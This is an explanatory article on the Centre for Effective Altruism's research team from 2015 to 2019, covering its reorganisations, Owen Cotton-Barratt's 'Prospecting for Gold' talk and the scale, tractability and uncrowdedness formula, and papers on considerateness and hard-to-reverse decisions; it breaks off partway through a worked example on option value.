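# The Centre for Effective Altruism's research team and its conceptual writing, 2015–2019

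## Who the researchers were and how their task changed

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and the community around it. Its members give money, choose careers or do research with that aim. Many of their disagreements are about causes, which are whole problem areas such as global health, animal welfare or the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilization. Cause prioritization is the attempt to compare these areas by how much good extra money or work would do in each.

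The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is an Oxford charity that supports the effective altruism community. It runs conferences, helps local groups and maintains some of the movement's main websites. Between 2015 and 2019 it employed a handful of researchers, who wrote about how to choose among causes and how a movement of altruists should behave. They produced short papers, a widely known talk and a website of concept summaries. Their place in the organization and the work CEA wanted from them changed several times in those years.

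### The Global Priorities Project, 2015–2016

In 2015 CEA was an umbrella for several largely autonomous organizations. 80,000 Hours gave career advice, Giving What We Can collected pledges to donate a tenth of one's income, Effective Altruism Outreach promoted the movement, and a central team handled shared operations. The Global Priorities Project was responsible for research on causes. CEA ran it with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a now-closed Oxford University institute that studied humanity's long-run prospects.

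The project combined research into basic questions, above all cause prioritization, with policy research and consulting. On the policy side, its researchers advised Britain's Department for International Development on giving more weight to cost-effectiveness and wrote a report on global catastrophic risks that more than 150 newspapers covered. This was probably too much work for such a small group. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Fundraising for 2017*, a prospectus for donors from the end of 2016, includes the project in a list of mistakes because it had been "insufficiently focused", with fragmented attention and no clear medium-term direction.

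Stefan Schubert, later the research team's first full-time member, joined CEA through its policy work. He had a doctorate in formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief and evidence) from Lund in Sweden and had been a postdoctoral researcher at the London School of Economics. He had also written a Swedish blog that checked politicians' arguments for fallacies. In a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Stefan Schubert on why it's a bad idea to break the rules* (2018), he recalled applying when CEA had positions open in the autumn of 2015. He gave no starting date, but he had been at CEA for "nearly two years" when the interview was recorded in about November 2017, so he probably started around the start of 2016.

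In July 2016 CEA's trustees put every team except 80,000 Hours under a single management. The philosopher Will MacAskill (2016), who was taking over as chief executive, gave the reasons in *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism*: teams had started to duplicate each other's projects, decisions that affected all of them were slow, and outsiders treated CEA as one organization anyway.

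The merger split the Global Priorities Project's policy work and its research on basic questions into separate teams in a new Special Projects Division, which also included a team that advised wealthy donors. MacAskill presented the research as an experiment, undertaken partly because members of the community had asked for it. He wanted work on cause prioritization and on "crucial considerations", ideas that could radically change how people evaluate their options. An example would be that most of the people one could help may not yet have been born. He called such work extremely important and extremely hard.

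### The fundamentals research team

CEA named the new group the fundamentals research team. According to *CEA update, August 2016*, Schubert and Owen Cotton-Barratt were drawing up a research agenda, and the research would formally begin within weeks. Cotton-Barratt split his time between CEA and FHI, and Pablo Stafforini, Amanda Askell and Ben Garfinkel helped part-time. Max Dalton, who had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and then completed a master's in economics, joined in late October. Until then, Schubert was the team's only full-time researcher, in an organization of about twenty people.

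The team ranked possible projects by their estimated impact in three respects: progress at the research frontier, value to the effective altruism community, and academic value. CEA meant to judge the results accordingly, probably by asking outside experts about work aimed at the frontier and using web traffic and reader surveys for work aimed at the community. It expected a small share of the output to account for most of the value.

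For a team of this size, the list of projects at the end of 2016 was long:

- a map of nearly 200 concepts in effective altruism research, made with help from the whole Special Projects Division, which became the EA Concepts website;
- an overview by Schubert of what bears on future investment in reducing catastrophic risks;
- work by Cotton-Barratt, on a grant from the Future of Life Institute, on priorities within AI alignment funding;
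- a series by Askell on "low-resilience credences", degrees of belief that a little new evidence would shift a long way, and on the value of gathering information compared with that of doing good directly;
- a paper by Garfinkel with a simple mathematical model of two opposite patterns, exponential progress over time (Moore's Law) and exponentially diminishing returns (Eroom's Law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards);
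- quantitative models for comparing causes, by Dalton, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt.

CEA had launched the concept map, but the other items were still in progress, and CEA thought it was too early to assess their value. It admitted that it had started several research teams over five years "with mixed results", and it planned to build a strong research culture and hire slowly. It also assigned probabilities to its ideas for 2017: 65% to a community research blog, 50% to expanding the concept map and 35% to a database of research projects for students.

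Within months of the team's start, CEA was preparing an academic institute at Oxford. It expected to leave most work aimed at influencing academia to the institute once it opened, although academic value had been one of the team's three criteria.

### The changes of 2017

The Special Projects Division lasted about seven months. The Centre for Effective Altruism announced in *CEA's strategic update for February 2017* that it would dissolve the division to narrow its focus.

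CEA closed philanthropic advising because the team had moved less money than expected, had added too little to the work of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, and fitted poorly with CEA's plans for an online donation platform. CEA had already decided not to expand its policy work, partly because it doubted that some of the work belonged at CEA, and Sebastian Farquhar, who led it, moved "across the hall" to FHI. The academic institute, which Hilary Greaves and MacAskill had founded, had won a first small grant and could now operate independently within the university.

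| Line of work | Until July 2016 | July 2016 to early 2017 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause prioritization and other basic questions | Global Priorities Project (CEA with FHI) | Fundamentals research team, CEA | CEA, with advice from FHI |
| Policy | Global Priorities Project (CEA with FHI) | Policy team, CEA | FHI |
| Advice to wealthy donors | Giving What We Can, under CEA | Philanthropic advising team, CEA | Closed; some of the work went to the charity Founders Pledge |
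| Academic institute | None | Preparations within CEA | Global Priorities Institute, Oxford University |

Cotton-Barratt is hard to place in any such table because he divided his time between CEA and FHI in 2016, agreed in early 2017 to direct CEA's research part-time, and was advising the team from FHI by the end of that year. The papers he wrote with CEA's staff are best regarded as shared work. The policy work Farquhar did after his move is FHI's.

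The fundamentals researchers were now CEA's only remaining research team. CEA still sponsored them but let them work independently, close to FHI and the new institute. Schubert and Dalton were full-time and Garfinkel part-time; CEA no longer listed Stafforini or Askell. CEA wanted research that would improve the intellectual community around effective altruism. This meant producing insights into the movement's norms and strategy and into issues that cut across causes, as well as resources to help people think about both. The brief was narrower than MacAskill's of the previous summer, and at first it coincided with a burst of publication. CEA's *Latest posts* page lists "Understanding cause-neutrality" on 10 March 2017 and "Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value" a week later.

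The team was independent until May, when it merged fully with the rest of CEA. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017) gives two explanations. The first is that the merger made coordination easier, which mattered more now that the team was turning from its own research to communicating other people's. The second, in the list of mistakes, is that the team had lacked a sufficiently focused research agenda early in the year. CEA had made nearly the same complaint about the Global Priorities Project a year before.

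After the merger, Dalton led the team, and Schubert was its only other member. Many ideas in effective altruism were unpublished or scattered across personal blogs, so the two set out to make them easier to find. They published a series of cause profiles, rewrote the movement's online introduction, and transcribed and collected recent research on a resources page. They also did strategy work and helped set up EA Grants, a funding programme that drew more than 700 applicants in its first summer.

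Some new research continued in the summer of 2017, when the team hosted several research fellows. Most of them published their results on the EA Forum, the community's discussion site. Danae Arroyos-Calvera wrote on disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a unit that adds the years people lose to early death to those they live in ill health. Alex Barry and Denise Melchin examined the Causal Networks Model, and Emily Tench studied community norms. CEA thought the fellowship was worthwhile, both for the research and for the skills the fellows gained, but that it should have planned some of the projects better and encouraged the fellows to work together more. It left open whether to run another.

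CEA was less positive about the team's own research. It wrote that the exploratory work of early 2017 had seemed "somewhat useful", but that the team was "not able to reliably generate important new considerations". MacAskill had described the team's task in similar terms in July 2016, so the team had fallen short of its most ambitious original aim.

The evidence for this verdict is limited. CEA offered no expert assessments or reader surveys of the kind it had planned a year earlier, and it remarked that research is hard to evaluate because many of its effects are indirect. The team also had well under a year between its formal start and the merger, never had more than two full-time researchers, and had its brief changed midway. Its failure to find crucial considerations on demand is weak evidence about whether such research can succeed. It is better evidence about what CEA could expect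 from two researchers, which was the question CEA had to decide. CEA had left academic value to the new institute and could not rely on the team to reach the research frontier, so the remaining criterion was usefulness to the community.

In its list of mistakes, however, CEA also regretted that the team had produced too little "original content" in the second half of 2017 because it had split its time among too many duties, and CEA promised more in 2018. "Original content" may have meant original articles rather than original research. Either way, CEA did not yet consider the team's writing finished.

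### How in-house research ended

The main project planned for 2018 was a series of articles on EffectiveAltruism.org giving an overview of current thinking in the movement and of CEA's approach to cause prioritization. CEA hoped the series would become a common reference work, and described the existing resources page as a trial version.

The team lost half its members almost at once. Schubert was still on it when CEA published its review on 18 December 2017, but by 20 March 2018, when Wiblin and Harris released their interview with him, he had moved to the Social Behaviour and Ethics Lab, a moral psychology group at Oxford University. In the interview, recorded while he was still at CEA, he argued that effective altruists closed down projects too slowly and should expect "creative destruction", the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for the way new products and methods in a market economy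 drive out old ones. He thought CEA had become a bit better at this.

The article series faded during 2018. In its *CEA update, February 2018*, CEA planned to update the content of EffectiveAltruism.org but did not mention new research. By the *CEA update, July 2018*, it was preparing a new version of the EA Forum and revising its *Effective Altruism Handbook*, a collection of articles, after criticism from readers. In November, CEA wrote in *CEA is fundraising for 2019* (2018) only that it "may publish" a collection of curated articles on the Forum to introduce newer members to core concepts. *CEA's 2019 annual review* lists neither an article series nor a research programme among the year's work. The *Handbook* may have replaced the series, but CEA did not say so in any of these documents.

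CEA also did not announce an end to its own research, and the date is unclear from the record. Apart from the fellows' work, most new research had stopped by the middle of 2017. Schubert left the following winter or early spring. At some point after December 2017, the "Research Team" was replaced by a "Content team", the name CEA used for Dalton's group in *Announcing a change of leadership at CEA* (2019). CEA had promised a full review of 2018 for early 2019, which might have clarified the date, but a change of chief executive delayed it, and by the end of April CEA was no longer certain that it would publish one that year.

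CEA announced on 8 February 2019 that Dalton would serve as interim executive director, although its later page *Mistakes we've made* puts the start in January. The trustees confirmed him in the post that October. On the same page, CEA attributed many of its failings in these years to running too many projects for its size and to having five leaders between 2016 and 2019, with frequent changes in its vision of what to take on. It also admitted that, because it lacked staff, it had not always published detailed evaluations of the projects it discontinued. The research team fits this description, although CEA did not name it as an example.

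## The talk "Prospecting for Gold" and the method of comparing causes

The best-known product of these years was a keynote at EAGxOxford, a conference for effective altruists, in November 2016. In *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) compared doing good to mining for gold. Gold stood for whatever his listeners valued, such as happier lives, less suffering or a better chance that humanity reaches the stars. He used this stand-in because real values are complicated, and he expected them to distract the audience from the tools for finding good opportunities. He thought most of those tools work the same way whatever one is looking for.

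One of Cotton-Barratt's early examples was Viktor Zhdanov, a Ukrainian biologist who helped bring about the programme to eradicate smallpox and so probably saved tens of millions of lives. Few people achieve anything on that scale. Cotton-Barratt asked why some people have much better opportunities than others, and how one could look for such opportunities.

### Heavy tails

Measuring five people and taking the average gives a rough idea of how tall people are. This method fails for gold because gold has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme cases hold much of the total. Five random patches of ground will probably contain no gold, and if one happens to lie on a rich seam, the average will be far too high. For solar power, the number of panels matters more than where they stand, although some places are sunnier than others.

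Cotton-Barratt argued that opportunities to do good, like gold, have a heavy-tailed distribution. So do incomes around the world and many other products of complex systems. His most direct evidence came from DCP2, a large comparison of health interventions in developing countries. He showed its cost-effectiveness estimates in columns, with the interventions in each column about ten times as cost-effective as those in the one before. Those in the best column were about 10,000 times as cost-effective as those in the worst.

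This is good evidence that interventions differ widely, but weaker evidence for the figure of 10,000. The ratio depends heavily on how bad the worst interventions are, and few donors choose between the best and the worst. Estimation errors also widen the range, since some interventions are in the top column partly because they were overestimated.

When value follows a heavy-tailed distribution, learning that an option is better than most can lower its expected value. Suppose that 90 out of 100 options are worth 1 each, nine are worth 50 each, and one is worth 10,000. An option picked at random has an expected value of about 105. Someone who then learns that it is one of the nine, and so better than 90% of the options, should lower that estimate to 50, because most of the expected value came from the small chance that it was the best option.

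It also limits what people can learn by trial and error. Cotton-Barratt rejected the approach of "we'll just do a load of stuff and see what comes out best". (The quotation may not be exact, as it comes from a heavily edited transcript made by two EA Forum users, velutvulpes and JJXWang, who found CEA's version hard to follow.) Nobody can try enough options to be likely to hit the rare best ones, or measure the results well enough to recognize them. Unlike miners, who can see gold, altruists usually have to infer that they have done good.

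Cotton-Barratt treated a project's value as the product of its area, the intervention compared with others in that area, and the team compared with others that might carry it out. A team that gets half as much out of every intervention therefore halves the project's value, whether the idea is excellent or poor. If only a mediocre team is available for an exciting intervention, it may be better to find another team or improve the existing one. A superb team may not deserve support if it works in an unimportant area.

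### Scale, tractability and uncrowdedness

Most of the talk's technical content concerns how to judge an area. The first miners to reach a new field pick up nuggets from the surface. Later ones need shovels and then heavy machinery, and each further ounce takes more work, which economists call diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt said that in global health, mass vaccination was probably the best buy 15 to 20 years earlier, but the Gates Foundation then funded much of it, and the best remaining options were less cost-effective.

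Cotton-Barratt took his three criteria from Holden Karnofsky, who had developed them at GiveWell from about 2013 under the names importance, tractability and uncrowdedness (also called neglectedness). According to the EA Forum's reference entry *ITN framework*, Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014. He had derived a similar formula from a model of research problems in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014).

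The informal criteria overlap. In *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, Robert Wiblin (2016) warned that people could count one observation three times. A neglected cause scores well on neglectedness, but it may also score well on importance, because the problem remains serious when nobody works on it, and on tractability, because nobody has yet tried the most promising approaches.

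Exact definitions prevent this. Let V be value, W the work already done on a problem, and s the share of the problem solved. The value of a little more work is then:

dV/dW = (dV/ds) × (ds/(dW/W)) × (1/W)

- **Scale**, dV/ds, is the value of solving a little more of the problem, per share solved. If every part of the problem matters equally, this is the value of solving all of it.
- **Tractability**, ds/(dW/W), is the share of the problem solved for a given proportional increase in work. A tractability of 0.2 means that 1% more work solves 0.2% of the problem.
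- **Uncrowdedness**, 1/W, is larger when people have done less work, because one more unit is then a bigger proportional increase.

Cotton-Barratt avoided the word "neglectedness" because some people use it to mean that a problem deserves more resources than it gets.

Dividing ds by dW/W is the same as multiplying ds/dW by W, and that W cancels against the 1/W at the end. The two ds terms also cancel, which leaves dV/dW. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) points out that Cotton-Barratt's own version instead measured progress in relative terms, which suits a statistic such as the number of bed nets distributed. This choice changes the first two terms but not the product.

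Two invented problems show how the formula works:

| Problem | Scale | Tractability | Work already done | Value of one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 2 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |

For problem A, 1% more work is 10 units, which solves 0.2% of the problem. That is worth 20, or 2 per unit of work. For problem B, 1% more work is half a unit, which solves 0.5% of the problem. That is worth 5, or 10 per unit of work. Problem B is ten times smaller, but an extra unit of work does five times as much good there, mainly because A already has twenty times as much work.

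### What the world should do and what one person should do

The formula gives the value of the next unit of work, which is a poor guide to how much work a problem should get in total. If tractability stays constant for both problems as work increases, the best way to divide the existing 1,050 units afresh would be 840 for A and 210 for B, four times as much for A. But the next unit should go to B, because B now has only 50.

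Cotton-Barratt called these absolute and marginal priority and used climate change as his example. The world should perhaps spend a great deal on it, but it already attracts much attention, so an extra person or dollar might do more elsewhere. He expected the claim that climate change is "not a high priority area" to sound wrong, and advised listeners to be sceptical of it. He thought much of the trouble was that "high priority" can mean either kind of priority. Individuals and small groups should usually look at marginal priority, while a debate about what society should do is often about absolute priority.

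He made an exception for anyone with a much better way of making progress on climate change than the usual work. This exception is important because a crowded problem can contain approaches that hardly anyone has tried, as Linda Linsefors later argued in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023). The ranking also depends on how broadly each problem is defined. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours' guide to its own version of the method, notes that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health. Comparing a broad problem with a narrow one can therefore mislead even if every number is right.

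### Dynamite, drills and the division of labour

Up to this point Cotton-Barratt had assumed almost nothing about what is valuable. He then asked his audience to suppose that they wanted as much gold as possible eventually and did not mind whether they got it this year.

Dynamite gets gold out quickly but destroys some of it for good. A drill might be about as efficient and do less damage. Some miners care only about this year's gold and will use whatever works best. If dynamite comes first, they will use it and destroy gold, but if the drill comes first, they will have little reason to switch to dynamite later. The order in which technologies appear can therefore affect how much gold people ever extract. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom have used this argument, known as differential progress, to favour wiser institutions and safety technologies ahead of developments that might threaten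 civilization. The argument depends on the drill being competitive, because if dynamite were far cheaper, an early drill would only delay the damage.

Cotton-Barratt then used comparative advantage, a standard idea in economics, to consider who should do which work. In his example, Harry, Hermione and Ron need to do research, mix potions and do wand work. Hermione is best at all three, but she can't do everything. Harry is decent at potions and nobody else is good at research, so Hermione should do the research. By the same reasoning, a mediocre technical researcher who communicates well might do more good by helping better researchers explain their work.

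Cotton-Barratt extended the idea to organizations and, more speculatively, to generations. People working in five years' time cannot solve next year's problems, so people alive now have a reason to take on the earliest challenges. They also have more influence than later people over how many will work on later problems.

Comparative advantage can also correct a misuse of the formula. If a thousand people all calculated that B was the better problem and moved to it, B would soon lose the advantage that drew them there. In the example above, with constant tractability, one more unit of work on B is worth no more than one on A once B has 250 units. 80,000 Hours similarly advises large groups to work out the best spread of people over problems, and then have each member consider where he or she is relatively strongest.

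### How sure Cotton-Barratt was

Towards the end, Cotton-Barratt discussed how a community can pool what its members know. He compared each person's ideas to pieces of a jigsaw map, some of them from the wrong puzzle. He advised people to tell others why they believe something, and to keep those reasons separate from how confident they are. Working something out for oneself doesn't guarantee that it is right, since he had sometimes "proved" a result and then found a mistake.

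His example was the claim that it costs about $3,500 to save a life from malaria. The community believed this because of randomized trials and GiveWell's analysis of them. Cotton-Barratt had believed it because people told him GiveWell said so. While preparing the talk, he checked GiveWell's website, which removed one step through which an error could have spread.

He then graded his own claims in the same way. He saw little room for error in the factorizations or in the distinction between absolute and marginal priority. He thought diminishing returns were robust, but said some smart people thought he overstated the case. Differential progress was supported by a few academic papers and by people whose judgement he respected, but it was counterintuitive and had received little scrutiny. He was one of the main people applying comparative advantage across time. Nobody had yet objected to the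 idea, but it had faced less scrutiny, so he advised taking it with "a bit more of a pinch of salt".

Cotton-Barratt was confident that the underlying distribution of opportunities is heavy-tailed, but not about how far the tail extends. As a caveat to the whole talk, he noted that in ordinary markets people notice which activities make money and move into them, which lowers returns there and shrinks the differences between activities. If altruists were equally good at finding and funding the best opportunities, those that remained would also be more alike. He did not think this "market" was efficient, but he didn't know how far from efficient it was, and he hoped that the tail would become thinner as the community grew.

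A donor needs to know how much the options still open differ, and the data on health interventions do not settle this. The range across all interventions may be much greater than the range among those still open. Mass vaccination, the talk's example of diminishing returns, shows how one large funder can use up some of the best options.

### Whether the formula helps

The factorization is an identity, so no evidence could refute it. The transcript's editors at first suggested that the cancelling of the terms needed justifying. A commenter who called the talk "my original", and so was presumably Cotton-Barratt, corrected them, saying that the cancelling is trivial and that the point to defend is that the separate terms are easier to understand or estimate than the whole.

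This is often true of uncrowdedness. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending at about $300 billion for global health and under $100 million for efforts against factory farming. Uncrowdedness is harder to judge for problems such as ageing, which few people work on directly but which much of biomedical research helps to solve. Scale is easy to compare within one kind of benefit. For example, cancer causes 8% of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7%. But comparing health with economic growth or the risk of extinction requires exchange rates that 80,000 Hours calls extremely uncertain.

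Tractability is usually the hardest of the three factors to estimate. Where good studies exist, one can estimate it from the cost-effectiveness of known interventions. But anyone who has those figures already knows roughly what the next dollar would achieve, and gains little from multiplying by the work already done and then dividing by it again. The formula is more useful where direct estimates are not available, as in political advocacy, original research and fields with no well-studied interventions, though tractability there is largely a matter of judgement. The method probably works best as a first sort, to decide which problems deserve a closer look. *Three factor framework for focus area selection*, an entry on CEA's own website Effective Altruism Concepts, describes the terms with suitable modesty as "slightly easier-to-estimate pieces".

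80,000 Hours is cautious about its own results too. Its scores imply that work on some problems is 10,000 times as effective as work on others, but it does not believe the real differences are so large. A very high score may be a mistake, and work on a problem that seems unimportant may turn out to be useful in unexpected ways. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems differ by at least four points on its scale, a factor of 100.

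Another difficulty arises when returns do not diminish. If every unit of work achieves the same amount, uncrowdedness falls as work accumulates, and tractability rises to offset this. MacAskill and colleagues find it odd to call a problem more tractable merely because people have already worked on it.

The terms can badly mislead when work has increasing returns. Suppose that solving a problem is worth 1,000 and takes 100 units of work, and that progress grows with the square of the work, so that 10 units solve 1% of the problem and 50 units solve 25%. After one unit, further work is worth 0.2 per unit. After 50 units it is worth 10 per unit, although the problem is far more crowded. The formula still gives the right answer if one uses the right tractability, which rises from 0.0002 to 0.5 between those two points. But someone who assumed 0.5 throughout would value work after the first unit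 at 500 per unit instead of 0.2.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest replacing uncrowdedness with leverage, which is the progress per unit of work from doing a little more, divided by the average progress per unit of work over the whole problem. Leverage is always 1 when returns are constant. In the example with increasing returns, it is 0.02 at the start and 1 at the halfway point, so it does not make early work look valuable when it isn't. The drawback is that one has to estimate how much work the whole problem will take, which is often unknown in research.

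### How quickly returns diminish

How much this matters depends on how common increasing returns are. Cotton-Barratt had already argued, in a series of posts on prioritizing research, that expected benefits often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. Suppose nobody knows whether a problem needs ten units of work or ten thousand, and each order of magnitude is equally likely. Every doubling of effort then has about the same chance of reaching the solution. The work may yield nothing until the problem is solved, but the expected return on each additional unit of work diminishes smoothly, and tractability in the formula stays constant.

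The team returned to the subject in May 2017, this time for charities. *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (Dalton and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) compared two ways of describing what extra money does. One is a "funding gap", a term donors often use, which implies that money is valuable until a charity fills the gap and much less valuable afterwards. The other is a curve of impact against funding. As Effective Altruism Concepts' *Room for more funding* summarizes the paper, the curve is usually clearer because returns generally diminish smoothly. Returns diminish smoothly partly because a charity can save money it cannot spend well this year, so it needs less next year and other donors can give elsewhere.

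Readers challenged the paper on increasing returns in the comments on the post that introduced it, *Returns Functions and Funding Gaps* (Dalton, 2017). One quoted the paper's view that true returns often increase over some intervals while expected returns generally decrease, and explained how both could be true. A charity may achieve nothing until it can afford a minimum order of bed nets. But a donor rarely knows how close the charity is to that point, and a sensible charity funds its best projects first, so on average later donations do less good than earlier ones. This defence is reasonable for small donors but weaker for a funder large enough to pay for the whole order.

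The critics also questioned how fast returns fall. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Diminishing returns* reports an argument by Michael Dickens, a writer on effective altruism, that animal advocacy and work on existential risk had no detectable diminishing returns. In *Against neglectedness*, the EA Forum user Arepo (2017) objected that 80,000 Hours gave neglectedness too much weight with very little justification.

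Open Philanthropy's models suggest that the right weight varies between fields. The EA Forum user ABlank (2024) reports in *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* that the funder tends to treat returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, and cites a model by Cotton-Barratt. With logarithmic returns, ten times as much spending cuts the value of the next dollar by 90%. But for GiveWell's grants, Open Philanthropy used a flatter curve in 2021, on which the same increase cuts that value by about 58%. On that curve, a field with a tenth of the spending has an advantage of about 2.4 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 under logarithmic returns.

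There is less evidence about the quality of teams, and Cotton-Barratt claimed no real view on it. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. But according to *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), economists have struggled to estimate how the returns to extra resources vary between scientists.

### Reception

The talk became popular in the community, mainly as an introduction. One reader of the transcript called it a nice visual guide to some economics and to cause prioritization, but thought it tried to do a lot and lacked a single clear point. When Cotton-Barratt took questions on the EA Forum (*AMA*, 2020), a questioner said that the talk's impact came from spreading an established way of thinking, roughly introductory economics plus the three factors, and from giving local groups an excellent discussion topic.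 Cotton-Barratt did not dispute this, and similarly said that his own contributions had often consisted of clarifying ideas or making them more coherent.

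## How a movement should behave: considerateness and hard-to-reverse decisions

CEA's researchers also asked how altruists should treat other people and which steps a young movement should put off. Many effective altruists are consequentialists, who judge actions only by their outcomes, so it can seem right to them to break a norm such as honesty whenever that would do more good. In 2017 the team published a paper arguing that this reasoning leaves out large harms that are hard to see.

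### Considerateness

*Considering Considerateness* (2017), by Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt, broadly defines people as considerate if their treatment of others "is notably guided by how they would like to be treated" (reprinted by Giving Compass, a website for donors). Being friendly or reliable usually does a little good directly, but the indirect effects can be much larger, because considerate people gain a better reputation and strengthen a culture of cooperation.

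Schubert gave an example of such hidden effects in an interview with Wiblin, which Wiblin and Harris published as a podcast episode. Someone who exaggerates a charity's effectiveness can see the extra donations, but the loss of trust in the community is hard to notice and harder to measure, so it is easy to leave out of the calculation. Consequentialists had long made this general point. Schubert thought the paper's contribution was to show that the effects are stronger for members of a community of do-gooders.

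How members behave inside the community affects their standing with other members and the community's social capital, meaning shared goods such as trust. The behavior outsiders see affects the reputation of the whole community, and sometimes trust in society at large. Schubert and colleagues concluded that considerateness should be "a surprisingly high priority" for such communities, and that to do the most good they might have to be much more considerate than common-sense morality requires.

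Wiblin put the argument in numbers. If one member of a ten-person movement exaggerates to raise money, people lose some trust in ten people. In a movement of 100, they lose some trust in 100, so the harm is ten times as large, although the extra donations are the same. Schubert agreed that this was broadly right. For example, if the exaggeration brings in $10,000 and the lost trust costs $200 per member, the smaller movement gains $8,000 overall and the larger one loses $10,000.

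This argument only works if the damage per member stays the same as the movement grows. The damage may well shrink, because one person's lie is weaker evidence about each of 100 people than about each of ten. If it fell to $20 per member in the larger movement, the total cost would be $2,000 in both cases and size would make no difference. The argument is more convincing for prominent members, whose conduct outsiders may take as typical, and for dishonesty about impact, since effective altruism's main selling point is that it gets the facts right.

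### Costs and exceptions

The paper acknowledged that considerateness has costs and that people should sometimes do without it. In the interview, Schubert accepted that breaking a norm can occasionally bring a very large benefit. He also said that Nick Bostrom, whose time is unusually valuable, should probably not spend much of it writing letters of recommendation for everyone who asks. Wiblin pointed out that people might come to believe that being effective gave them a licence to be rude. Schubert agreed and said he was not excusing rudeness.

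A harder problem arises when someone asks for advice on a project that seems hopeless. Schubert thought honesty should usually take priority over niceness. He said the authors had argued at length about the title and had perhaps chosen the wrong one, because readers took the paper as advice to be nice, when its claim was that people should follow norms. But the paper's own definition encourages that reading, because it refers to how people would like to be treated, and many would rather not hear that their project is failing. Schubert mentioned considering people's long-term interests as one solution. That is reasonable, but it gives the adviser more room to decide what is good for others and gives less weight to how they would like to be treated.

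He thought effective altruists should work out their own standards for questions of evidence and belief, which are central to the movement, and might demand more evidence than is usual. For everyday conduct, he thought it was easier to follow the norms that outsiders already use to judge them.

Readers of the paper's summary on the EA Forum raised other difficulties. One worried that considerate people would become too meek to ask busy experts for help, so the experts would hear only from inconsiderate people, even if the considerate ones had better requests. Someone replied that staying silent is often not the considerate choice, since many people like having the chance to help, especially if they feel free to refuse. The first reader accepted this.

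Another reader pointed out that people can use demands for niceness as a weapon, by attacking others fiercely over small mistakes or loudly threatening to leave unless they get their way. Such critics may still have a point, so the reader suggested checking whether they are willing to discuss it. This test is useful but can be abused, because a person accused of serious misconduct can always call the accuser uncooperative.

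In a third exchange, one commenter wanted a norm against talking about people behind their backs. Another cited research in which groups used negative gossip to restrain uncooperative members, who feared for their reputations. The first commenter answered that this would justify gossip only as a punishment, and that there were probably better punishments. Gossip also matters for the paper's main argument, because a bad reputation can deter people only if others talk about them.

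### Four norms, and an objection from ordinary morality

Emily Tench, one of CEA's research fellows in the summer of 2017, developed the idea in *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms* (2017). She compared trust to a shared water supply, which each person is tempted to pollute because a little pollution seems harmless. From a long list of norms, with the help of discussions and a poll, she chose four that people tend to undervalue:

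- being intellectually humble, although confident people often enjoy higher status;
- discussing disagreements collaboratively, although people naturally want to win;
- being extraordinarily honest, which rules out misleading statements that are technically true, although honesty invites criticism and can hurt people;
- assisting others, although this takes time and some people will not return the favour.

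Tench was most confident about humility, and noted the irony. Her example of dishonesty was GiveWell, whose two founders had once promoted it online without revealing who they were. When others found out, GiveWell apologized publicly and informed its donors, which limited the damage.

A commenter objected that ordinary morality already condemns this kind of deception, so the case is no evidence for extraordinary honesty. The commenter also argued that people have always cared about their reputations, and that common-sense morality developed under that pressure. If being much more helpful or honest than usual were beneficial, the commenter asked, why had politicians, businesses and social movements not discovered this?

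*Considering Considerateness* suggests part of an answer. In the example above, a member of the 100-person movement whose exaggeration costs $20,000 personally bears perhaps $200, so norms that suit an individual's reputation may be too lax for the community. But political parties and religious movements have faced the same problem for centuries, and the objection applies to them too. Tench gives more direct evidence on overconfidence, citing findings that when people are 90% confident, they are right less than half the time. This supports extra humility, but the case for extra helpfulness rests mostly on argument.

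Other altruists nevertheless found the general advice attractive. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends helpfulness, honesty, compromise and friendliness "to a greater degree", arguing that people with shared aims can cooperate even more than self-interested people can. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Why altruists should be cooperative* makes a similar argument and cites the CEA paper.

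### Reversibility and option value

A good reputation is easier to destroy than to build. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), by Schubert and Garfinkel, also uses this as one of its three examples, along with becoming political and growing large. An apolitical movement can ally itself with a party at any time, but it may struggle to lose the association afterwards. Growth is hard to reverse because a large movement can hardly shrink without serious damage.

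Option value is the expected value of having a choice available. The idea comes from finance, and environmental economists use it heavily, according to the EA Forum's entry *Option value*. For example, people who may never visit Sequoia National Park can have a reason to pay a tax for its upkeep, because they might want to go one day.

Schubert and Garfinkel defined the reversibility of a move from state A to state B as the inverse of the direct cost of returning to A. If going back costs 10, reversibility is 0.1. If going back is impossible, the cost is infinite and reversibility is zero. The direct cost covers only the switch itself. For a national park that someone has built on, it includes demolishing the buildings and replanting the trees, but not the lost tax revenue from the displaced businesses.

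By this definition, becoming political is harder to reverse than staying apolitical. If becoming political is easy, an apolitical movement can still take up most opportunities open to political movements, such as a partnership with an influential activist group, but a political movement can't easily go back to recruiting from across the political spectrum.

Schubert and Garfinkel recommended considering five main factors: the new strategy's "core expected value", meaning its expected value if the movement never leaves it; its reversibility; the direct cost of adopting it; uncertainty about its core expected value; and uncertainty about its reversibility and direct cost. To see how these interact, take an invented example in which staying small is worth 100 and growing large is equally likely to be worth 180 or 40. The core expected value of growth is 110, so if the movement had to decide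 at once, it should grow unless the direct cost of growing was more than 10.

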